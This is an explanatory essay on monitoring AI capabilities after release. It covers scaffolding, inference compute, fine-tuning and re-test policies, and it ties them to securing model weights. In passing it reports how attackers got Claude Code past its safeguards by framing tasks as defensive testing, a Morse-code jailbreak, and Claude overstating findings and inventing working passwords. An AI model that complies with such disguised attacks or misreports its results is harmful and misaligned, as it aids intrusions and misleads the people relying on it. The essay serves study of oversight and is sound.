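# Monitoring AI capabilities after release, and why it depends on secure model weights

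## What is being monitored after a model is released, and who can do it?

Post-release capability monitoring means checking whether an AI model can do more than its developer found before release. Developers of the most capable models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and choose safeguards based on the results. The results can go out of date even if nobody retrains the model, because users and researchers keep finding better ways to instruct it, connect it to other software or adapt it. Developers therefore repeat some of their tests, watch how customers use the model, and tighten the safeguards when they find a new ability. Much of this works only while the developer alone holds the model, because the developer cannot watch or restrict a copy on someone else's machines.

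GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, is an early case. Before releasing it, OpenAI hired outside security experts to test how much it would help a hacker. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), they found that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws if the source code was short enough, but did poorly at building exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. Thirteen months after the release, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, described a 91-line program that gave GPT-4 a terminal, a web browser, a code interpreter and a long prompt urging it not to give up. They tested it on 15 real flaws that were public but that many users had not yet patched. Given the public description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 within five attempts. A single attempt worked 40% of the time,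 which put the cost of a successful exploit at about $8.80, compared with a rough estimate of $25 for a human expert.

Part of the improvement may come from changes to GPT-4 rather than from the 91 lines, because OpenAI had updated the model in the meantime (the version in the 2024 experiment had a knowledge cutoff in November 2023). GPT-4 also relied heavily on the public descriptions, and without them it exploited only one of the 15 flaws. The same program exploited none of the flaws with nine other models, so it helped only where the model already had some underlying ability.

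Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, made a better-controlled comparison by keeping the test fixed. With better tools and a better-designed agent, they raised the top score on one part of an existing security benchmark from 0.05 to 1.00, and on a harder part from 0.24 to 0.76. They still thought such tools were far from having a practical impact. Willison reports in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that a successor system then found a previously unreported flaw in the database software SQLite.

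Perhaps OpenAI's testers should have written the 91 lines themselves, but that would not solve the general problem. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that developers try to anticipate such improvements but cannot predict everything people will do with a model, including spending more computing power on each answer, building new software around it, or combining it with data the developer never had. These gains cost little compared with training, and once someone publishes a recipe for the surrounding software, anyone can copy it. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, also concede that most systems built on leading models do not meaningfully advance what those models can do. Anyone monitoring for new abilities therefore has to find a few exceptions among a very large number of ordinary products.

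### Weights, tests and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine what the model can do. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Users of a hosted model send requests to servers that the developer or its partners run, and get answers back without receiving the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download.

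A developer that controls the servers running its model can switch the model off for everyone after release, which it could not do if outsiders had already downloaded the weights. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 redeployed* (2026) announced their return after the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

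Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability in a test. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it a poor prompt, too few tools or too little time. Before GPT-4's release, the non-profit Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could copy itself to new servers and acquire money and computing power, and found it ineffective. But the group had only early versions of the model and could not fine-tune them, that is, train them further on examples of the task. OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that a reliable judgement would need both the final version and fine-tuning by the testers. Since no tester can try everything, developers increasingly ask the narrower question of what an attacker with given resources could get out of the model in a given time, according to Goemans and colleagues.

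A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are necessary. For instance, in the second version of OpenAI's safety policy, a model crosses the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Nine of the twelve company policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, contain thresholds of some kind.

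Some safeguards limit what users can get from a model, by training it to refuse, screening requests and answers with separate programs called classifiers, or closing accounts. Others protect the weights from theft. A developer can change its safeguards without changing what the model is able to do. Anthropic at first judged its Mythos-class models too dangerous to release because of their skill at finding software flaws. In June 2026 it put one on general sale, saying it now had confidence in new guardrails (Goldman, 2026). That decision depends on an estimate of what the model can do, so guardrails that were adequate on release day may stop being adequate if someone finds a technique that makes the model more capable.

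### Capability, misuse and incidents

Companies and governments use the word "monitoring" for at least three activities, so people can easily mistake a promise of one for a promise of another.

- **Capability monitoring** asks what the model can do. Its main instrument is the re-test, a capability evaluation repeated on a model after release.
- **Misuse monitoring** asks what people are trying to do with the model. The developer examines requests and answers for signs of fraud, hacking or weapons work.
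- **Incident monitoring** collects cases in which something went wrong, such as a harm, a fault or a safeguard that failed, whether or not anybody intended it.

The vocabulary for monitoring after release is not settled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 papers and three workshops for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. It defines monitoring broadly, as any measurement once a system is in at least partial operation, and divides it into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Misuse comes under security. Growth in a model's abilities has no category of its own; the closest is functionality, which covers whether the system continues to work as intended. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) instead sorts monitoring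 by the source of the information: data on how businesses integrate and use a model, data on use within particular applications, and data on impacts and incidents. A company can therefore truthfully say that it monitors its models after release even if nobody there is looking for new abilities.

The distinction also affects the remedy. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs if the user asked in Morse code, a problem discovered only after release. This looks more like a gap in the safeguards than a new ability, because the model could presumably have produced the instructions all along. The developer needs to close that gap. If the model turns out to be more capable than expected, closing one gap is not enough, because the developer chose all the safeguards for a weaker model.

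Misuse can be very good evidence about capability. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using its programming tool Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually, and they told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people made decisions such as whether to move to active exploitation and which data to take. The attackers mostly used ordinary open-source hacking tools and focused their own development work on connecting them.

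Anthropic learned from this case that a model it already sold could carry out most of an intrusion when used in a suitable framework. In its announcement, Anthropic distinguished between its systematic evaluations, which had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and its tracking of real attacks. It had expected these capabilities to grow, but it was struck by how quickly they had done so at scale.

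I would not put too much weight on the percentage, because Anthropic inferred it from the pace and volume of requests. The report also does not name the version of the model, which makes it difficult to compare the case with any particular pre-release test. Claude frequently overstated its findings and at times claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. A case like this shows that the model can do at least this much for skilled and well-funded people, but leaves open how much it would do for a beginner.

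Incidents can work in the same way without an attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI restored limited internal access to a model built for long tasks, after a pause over safety failures. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reported that monitoring the model's use inside the company had revealed behaviour that existing tests missed. The model's persistence made it useful for long mathematical work but also gave it more chances to go wrong.

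### Who can see what

No single party sees all of this. The division below is approximate, since contracts and privacy rules shift the boundaries.

| Observer | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests to its own hosted model, and the answers; the weights, which let it test with fine-tuning and without safeguards | Use of rival models; what customers do with the answers; copies outside its control |
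| Cloud host | Who rents computing power and how much; some traffic to the models it offers | The purpose of a customer's work; activity on other clouds or private machines |
| Outside evaluator | Results of its own tests, through a customer account or special access | Other users' requests; the weights of a hosted model |
| Government institute | Results of tests on open-weight models, and on hosted ones by agreement | Most customer traffic |
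| Public | Published techniques, and whatever users stumble on | Usage logs, unpublished tests and unreported incidents |

The developer of a hosted model is best placed to monitor its use, but can't see how other companies' models are used. Anthropic noted that it could see only the use of Claude, so its belief that the espionage case reflected patterns across other leading models was an inference. If an attacker divides the work between two companies' models, each company sees only the part done with its own model.

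Outsiders make up for poorer access with numbers and variety. Fang and colleagues needed only the paid access that OpenAI sold to any programmer. Specialist firms have since made a business of such testing. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a new benchmark of offensive tasks, such as gaining higher privileges on a machine or reaching a restricted network, from Irregular, a testing lab that works with OpenAI and Anthropic. Irregular and its competitors are building new tests because the older, static ones no longer capture how the strongest models behave in realistic surroundings. An evaluator who uses an old test to assess newer techniques may learn only that the model has reached the maximum score.

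Government institutes test both open-weight and hosted models. They can test an open-weight model without asking anyone, but they need the developer's cooperation to test a hosted one. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026, according to its parent agency, NIST. The UK AI Security Institute had the developer's cooperation to test Anthropic's hosted Mythos Preview. About a month after the launch, it reported that a newer version had completed both of its simulated networks for hacking tests, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had previously solved, in 3 of 10. This newer version was a different checkpoint, a later saved state of the model with its own weights. The result is therefore good evidence of fast development at Anthropic, but it does not show that the launch version had become stronger. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities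 advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) presented the result as Mythos gaining new capabilities.

Sometimes another company finds the problem. According to reporting summarised by InfoQ (2026), the export controls of June 2026 followed a warning to the White House from Amazon's security team, which had found a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) in Fable 5. That finding reached people who could act on it, but this is far from assured. Rao and colleagues list the lack of information sharing, including about incidents, as a problem in every category of monitoring.

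### The proposal of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contains an early statement of what developers should do after releasing a model. The white paper has 24 authors from universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They reasoned that a release exposes a model to far more people and tools than any test team can supply, and that fine-tuning, better prompts and programs built around the model could bring out abilities that the original assessment had missed. A single assessment made before release would then no longer describe the model as people use it.

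Under one proposal, developers would regularly repeat a lightweight version of the risk assessment on released models, for example every three months, and account for any new enhancement techniques. They would learn of these techniques by following publications and watching what customers built. They would also repeat the assessment before any large update, open channels for reporting incidents, and promptly change the safeguards if a model moved into a different risk category. They would keep the legal and technical means to withdraw a model at short notice.

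In an earlier survey, 97% of the 51 specialists who responded agreed that the leading laboratories should continually evaluate models for dangerous capabilities after deployment. Anderljung and colleagues gave every three months as an example of how often to do this, but did not base it on any measurement of how fast enhancements arrive. They also suggested that a model with uncertain risks might be cleared after perhaps 12 months of monitoring without clear evidence of severe risk, which assumes that most of the important techniques will have appeared by then. Most large developers have since included some schedule of evaluation in their policies, and some legal codes now require monitoring after release.

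The white paper notes in a footnote that a developer may be able to update the safeguards only if the model has not yet spread, for example because users access it through the developer's servers. Whether periodic reassessment protects anyone therefore depends on how a model gains abilities after training, how people detect those gains, and what they can still do about them.

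## How can a model gain capabilities after release?

Better prompts, new tools and more time to work can improve a released model without changing its weights, so any customer of a hosted model can try them. Further training changes the weights, and requires either a copy of them or the developer's help.

Goemans and colleagues use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that come from neither pre-training (the long initial training run) nor the standard training that follows it. They distinguish three types.

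Inference gain comes from increasing inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it answers or acts. In recursive self-aggregation, for example, a model repeatedly combines several of its own attempts into better ones. With this method, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

Systems gain comes from what people add to a model, such as tools, elaborate prompts, fine-tuning for a narrow job, or scaffolding. Scaffolding is software around the model that plans steps, calls tools, keeps notes or coordinates several copies. Big Sleep, the Google system that found the SQLite flaw, gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. Goemans and colleagues describe it as the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a flaw still unknown to the software's makers.

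Asset gain is the capability a model gains when someone combines it with something its developer and testers do not have, such as classified data on software flaws or pathogens, a government's expertise in nuclear physics, or specialised hardware.

Real systems often combine these types. A hacking agent might need a scaffold to recognise flaws and a lot of inference compute to search many programs. The taxonomy leaves out developer updates because ordinary retraining counts as an improvement to the model itself. The table includes them because a user may see a more capable model under the same name.

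| Source of gain | Who can produce it | Main cost | Does it take the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Any user | Some time, and longer requests and answers | No |
| Tools and scaffolding | Any programmer with access to the model | Engineering time, and more computing per task | No |
| More inference compute | Anyone who can pay for it | Usage fees or rented chips | No, although the developer of a hosted model can set limits |
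| Fine-tuning | Whoever holds the weights, or customers if the developer offers it as a service | Usually a small fraction of the original training compute, plus data | Yes, or the developer's help |
| Restricted data or equipment | The few organisations that have it | Obtaining the asset | Not always, but an owner of secret data may want to run the model on its own machines |
| Update | The developer, or anyone else who holds the weights | Anything from a brief fine-tune to a large training run | Yes |

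### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements on different tests are hard to compare. Seven more points on a maths test may be a bigger or smaller step than seven more points on a test of general knowledge. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimates how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement, and calls this the compute-equivalent gain.

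Let f(C) be the score a model reaches with training compute C, assuming that the developer spends the compute as efficiently as possible. Suppose an enhancement raises the model's score to f(C′), the score a model trained with compute C′ would reach without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

If every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a test score, an enhancement worth 7 points has a gain of 10^0.7, or about 5. On a test where tenfold compute adds only 3 points, the same 7 points would have a gain of 10^(7/3), or about 215. A very high gain can therefore mean either that the enhancement is powerful or that extra training compute barely raises scores on that test, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge.

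The surveyors used published results rather than running their own experiments. They covered fourteen techniques in five groups: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing between several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Few of the original papers measured the whole curve f, so the surveyors usually looked for a small model with the enhancement that beat a larger model without it, which gives a lower bound on the gain. For instance, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and some other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so its gain on those tests is more than 20. It did not improve significantly on translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system.

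Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. The one-time compute they required ranged from none, for prompts and most scaffolds, to about 10% of the compute used in pre-training, and was often below 0.1%. By the survey's estimate, the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so 0.1% would be $50,000. These figures exclude labour, which can be considerable. One technique required people to label 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning. The cost of running the model often did not rise, but it rose about 100-fold for a scaffold that searches through many lines of reasoning, and 200-fold for a method that generates 100 solutions and has another model pick the best.

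The individual figures are rough. Google's researchers fine-tuned the language model PaLM on scientific papers with the mathematical notation preserved. On a difficult maths test, this helped more than making the model 67 times larger. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a curve instead, they got a gain of 1,700 for the same fine-tuning, and 1.2 million when the model could also take a majority vote among its answers. They thought some of these estimates were implausibly high. The measure also fails completely when a scaffold lets a model do something no bare model can, because there is then no C′.

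The survey is now mainly useful as history, because its models date from 2023 or earlier and ordinary products have since adopted many of its techniques. The survey itself found smaller gains from asking a model to reason step by step when it recalculated them using more recent models. For someone monitoring a released model, the relevant baseline is also the best set-up that the developer tried before release, rather than the bare model. A technique with a gain of 20 adds nothing new if the developer had already used it in testing.

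### Prompting, tools and scaffolding

Prompting is the easiest technique to try. With a few solved examples in the prompt, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter version without examples on a group of language tests. Prompts seem to matter less for recent models on tests with a simple format. The research group Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on 198 difficult multiple-choice questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be due to chance on a test of that size.

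Scaffolds matter more when a task takes many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software, Epoch AI reported that changing only the scaffold moved the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on the harder SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

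Comparisons like these can be misleading because the same model in the same scaffold rarely gets the same score twice. In an earlier study, scores from ten runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore compared the effect of changing the scaffold, which they call the harness, with the effect of rerunning the test. They tested seven models in three popular scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line.

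None of the three scaffolds was consistently the best. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model to run in all three, solved 36 to 38 of the 45 whichever scaffold it used. On the larger set of easier tasks, which only four of the models attempted, eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds were within 5 points.

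Some effects were real, but their direction depended on the model. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the others on the larger set, apparently because it did not continue answers that had hit a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. The hard set has only 45 tasks, so the test would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

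Liu and Han also found that a tool can raise a score without making the model better at the task. In early runs the models had web access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. The test machine can also affect the result. Anthropic found a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, between the set-ups with the most and the fewest machine resources. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores rose significantly after a major upgrade in February 2026, but Epoch AI changed the scaffold, the environments and the token limits at the same time, so the increase cannot be credited to the scaffold alone.

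Liu and Han's result is good evidence that swapping one competent, general-purpose scaffold for another does little to improve the strongest models' performance on this kind of work. They didn't test the effect of giving suitable tools to a model that had none, which is closer to what Project Zero did in 2024. They also didn't test scaffolds that specialists build for a specific dangerous task, such as the framework the 2025 attackers put around Claude Code.

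Weaker models seem to depend more on their scaffold. Epoch AI takes this view, and *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites the same finding from a comparison called Harness-Bench. If this holds generally, a better scaffold may improve a small open-weight model more than a leading hosted one.

### More inference compute

Evaluators use tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, to measure how long it works. A user can let the model use more tokens, either on one long attempt, which gives it time to notice and correct mistakes, or on many short attempts in the hope that one succeeds. Most tests limit the number of tokens to keep costs down.

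The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the testing lab Irregular raised the token limit in AISI's hacking tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Many individuals could afford that, although an evaluator pays far more in total because it needs many tasks and several attempts at each. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

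A higher token limit also lets a model complete longer tasks. At 2.5 million tokens, one recent model had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take an expert about 40 minutes. At 50 million tokens, it could manage tasks of about four hours, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, The Last Ones, would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

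More tokens do not help on every benchmark. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same scaffold and raised the token limit on five benchmarks. The gains below are averages across the models, measured from a token limit at the upper end of what evaluators typically allow.

| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
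|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and has a margin of 11 points either way. The gains on the two software benchmarks are smaller than the increase of about 25% that AISI reported there because the table starts from token limits that were already generous, whereas AISI compared a limit of 10 million tokens with one of 1 million.

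A model gains the most from extra tokens when it gets feedback on whether its answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the models got this feedback after each try, and 9.3 points when they did not. Even the lower figure overstates the practical gain, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any submission was right, and a real user might not know which one to trust. Hackers can often tell which attempt is right, because an exploit either works or fails. AISI suggests that this is why long runs help with hacking and programming but hardly at all with medical advice, where a model cannot test its answer.

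### Fine-tuning and restricted assets

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it. Customers of a hosted model can fine-tune it only if the developer offers that service, and the developer can then inspect the training data.

Models can also generate the data used to train them further. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, language models wrote programming puzzles and tried to solve them. The researchers kept the solutions that ran correctly and trained the models on them. This took about 0.04% of the original training compute and improved the smallest model more than a 22-fold increase in compute would have. However, the models had not previously been fine-tuned for programming, and the gain would be smaller for a model that had.

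Some of what a model learns this way is how to work with a particular scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* cites a training system, Polar, that raised a Qwen model's score by 22.6 points when the model worked in OpenAI's Codex. The gain was only 0.6 points in Qwen's own scaffold, probably because the model already knew how to use it. Liu and Han also mention that models fine-tuned in one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when researchers moved them to another.

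The gain from restricted assets is harder to assess because the people who could measure it have reasons to keep it secret. Goemans and colleagues, citing Davidson and colleagues, say that specialised data has produced improvements equivalent to 1,000 times more training compute. But the data behind figures of that size in the 2023 survey was scientific papers and human feedback on ordinary requests. These results show that the right data can greatly improve performance on a particular test, but not what effect classified data would have.

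Equipment can matter as much as data. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 system that connected GPT-4 to a liquid-handling robot. The system took a one-line request to make a substance such as ibuprofen, searched the web, planned the procedure, and wrote the robot's code and instructions for human helpers. Goemans and colleagues treat robots more generally as a separate, future source of capability gains, because a model that controls a body can cause physical harm through an ordinary mistake.

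Only organisations that hold a restricted asset can produce this kind of gain. That limits how many people a developer needs to worry about, but it also makes outside testing difficult. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national security authorities on tests that include such assets, though they doubt that results from one asset would apply to another.

### Updates and continual learning

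When an updated model keeps its name, the update can look like a gain by a fixed model, as happened with the newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the earlier checkpoint completed a 32-step simulation called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. It could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones twice as often, but ten attempts are too few to tell how large the improvement was. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, notable jumps in ability do not always require the release of a new model.

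People can also mistake a larger improvement from one model to the next for a gain by a single, unchanged model. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions, and its o1 model scored 77%. Epoch AI believes that o1 was GPT-4o with a relatively small amount of additional training in reasoning and more inference compute. If so, o1 shows how much a little further training can improve a model. But customers with access to GPT-4o could not have produced o1 themselves, and OpenAI could test o1 as a new model before releasing it.

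Continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights while people use it, would remove that opportunity. By contrast, when a present-day assistant remembers a user's name, it looks the name up in stored text and its weights stay the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical programming assistant that learns from which of its suggestions people accept. After months of conversations with security researchers, it could become better at attacking software without anyone intending this. It might also learn that people who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, and so refuse less often. The developer's measurements of the assistant's abilities and choice of safeguards would both gradually go out of date.

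The main technical obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. This could also be a safety problem, because a model could forget its training to refuse dangerous requests, which is stored in the same weights as everything else. The Oxford essay proposes that developers log what a model learns and automatically repeat the evaluations once it differs too much from the version they tested. In January 2026 its author thought continual learning at scale was still quite far off for leading models, and in June Goemans and colleagues described current models as largely static.

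### Does the base model set the limit?

Goemans and colleagues themselves raise the objection that scaffolds and extra tokens can only bring out what the base model makes possible, so developers and regulators should concentrate on the model. They concede that the best-known successes, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier.

A good deal of evidence suggests that the benefit of scaffolds and extra tokens depends on the underlying model. The scaffold that made GPT-4 a capable hacker achieved nothing with weaker models. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, which Liu and Han cite, scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold. Most of those results are single runs, but the difference is large. More tokens don't make up for a weak model either. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making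 progress well before it ran out of tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability.

Goemans and colleagues reply that less capable systems matter too. If cheap techniques make weaker models dangerous, more people can do harm, even though the best systems still depend on the best models. They note that the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They want governance of models to continue, with added measures for the systems people build and the computing power they rent.

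Gains after release will not necessarily become less important as models improve, although the objection is correct about where the largest differences come from. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally scored higher at large token limits, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. AISI likewise found that the gap between newer and older models widened as it gave them more tokens. The strength of the base model therefore affects how much people can gain from it later, at least when they do so by letting it work for longer.

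## How do developers re-test released models, and what are they bound to do?

A full evaluation of a released model can take a month, so developers cannot practically repeat one every time somebody publishes a better scaffold. Each company therefore needs a rule for when to re-test. These rules vary widely, and many companies promise no regular schedule.

### The steps of a re-test

Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) in February 2026, but that version still describes in detail how a re-test works.

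Anthropic made a preliminary assessment of new models, and of existing ones when it saw a need, to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model qualified if its effective compute had grown at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment when neither condition applied. Otherwise Anthropic did no further testing.

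Effective compute resembles the compute-equivalent gain that Davidson and colleagues used, but it compares a model with an older one and can rise through either a larger training run or better algorithms. Anthropic called the concept fairly new and said it might switch to another measure.

A screening test can then show whether a model needs the full evaluation. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* (April 2026) describes one for hacking. The model gets ten attempts at each of a set of simple puzzles with a single target and few defences. If it solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in every category, Meta rates the risk as "moderate or lower" and stops there. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk as "high" and moves on to harder tests, such as breaking into a network of several machines without setting off an alarm. The planned deployment has to wait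 for the results.

That last rule only works for a model that hasn't been released yet. If a model already has customers, the developer must decide whether to restrict it while the longer tests run.

The full evaluation in Anthropic's policy had four parts. The company had to identify the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, then run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. The testers had to try as hard as a realistic attacker would, using scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompts, and they worked on versions without refusal training because an attacker might get past the safeguards or steal the weights. Finally, they had to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round of testing.

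The evaluation therefore had to account for some future progress. Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in "widely accessible" techniques, meaning those that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or much custom infrastructure. This definition excluded most gains from restricted assets, such as classified data. The policy left some margin for later improvements, although Anthropic said they were very difficult to estimate.

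The developer then compares the results with the threshold. The lower of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below this threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic warned in its policy that this situation might last for a substantial period.

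Comparisons get harder as models approach a threshold. Another of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do this, but wrote on its policy updates page that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that it would not rely on that judgement alone.

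Developers can also change their thresholds. Meta used to ask whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now generally asks whether it would "substantially contribute" to one, a threshold that is easier to meet. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. A re-tested model could therefore get a different rating without having gained any new ability.

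The last step is to decide on safeguards. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer did this based on a written report. If a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, they could approve temporary ones, such as blocking some answers, passing certain subjects to a weaker model, or making automated monitoring more sensitive. For security, they could move the weights to an isolated network. If temporary measures were not enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from use or, if the weights were not secure enough, delete them. It expected to do this only rarely.

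### What should trigger a re-test?

Anthropic defined effective compute by the performance of a pre-trained model and planned to track it during pre-training. A released model's effective compute therefore stays the same unless someone retrains it, no matter how good the scaffolds around it become. The fourfold rule in Anthropic's policy helped decide when a new model needed full tests, but only the six-month rule dealt with improvements in how people use an old one.

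Anthropic used calendar time because it could not measure the combined effect of these improvements. With a fixed schedule, testing doesn't depend on anyone noticing a particular technique first. But improvement is uneven, so a six-month interval could contain several important techniques or none. A technique that appeared just after one round could go without a formal test for six months, plus about a month for the next evaluation.

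Developers can more easily notice a change in access or features because they make it themselves. Meta's framework calls for a new report when the company releases a model with significant changes that materially increase dangerous capabilities. Its examples include new tools, scaffolding, and the ability to work with images or control robots. Deciding which changes are material is difficult. Meta presumes that a model keeps its old risk rating after a "non-material" modification, even one that increases a relevant capability. Several small improvements could therefore add up to a large one without any of them requiring a new report.

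New evidence is the most flexible trigger. Meta promises to update a report promptly if a change in circumstances, such as a major incident, materially alters its earlier assessment. This could cover an outsider's new technique, but someone at the company has to hear about it, understand its importance and persuade colleagues that it changes the assessment.

The 91-line program that made GPT-4 much better at hacking shows how these rules differ. OpenAI did not release a new model or product when Fang and colleagues published their results. Under a rule like Meta's, a developer would have had to re-test only if it decided that this one paper materially changed its view of the risk. Under a six-month rule, the next round of tests would have taken place anyway. The testers would still have had to build a similar program, but they would have been looking for recent improvements.

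### From three months to Risk Reports

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, called for evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. A year later, the company reviewed its compliance and found that it had completed its latest round of evaluations three days past the three-month deadline. Anthropic said the delay had given its teams time to improve their elicitation and so produce better evaluations.

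The second version, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. The new version also clarified the definition of the interval, which had been ambiguous.

The concern about quality was reasonable, because the same review found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. A hurried test that omits them could give false reassurance. But a three-day delay is weak evidence that teams need three more months, and the longer interval gave new techniques twice as long to spread between tests. Anthropic could have kept a quick screening test every three months and allowed more time for the full evaluation. The screening test would have resembled the lightweight assessment that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023.

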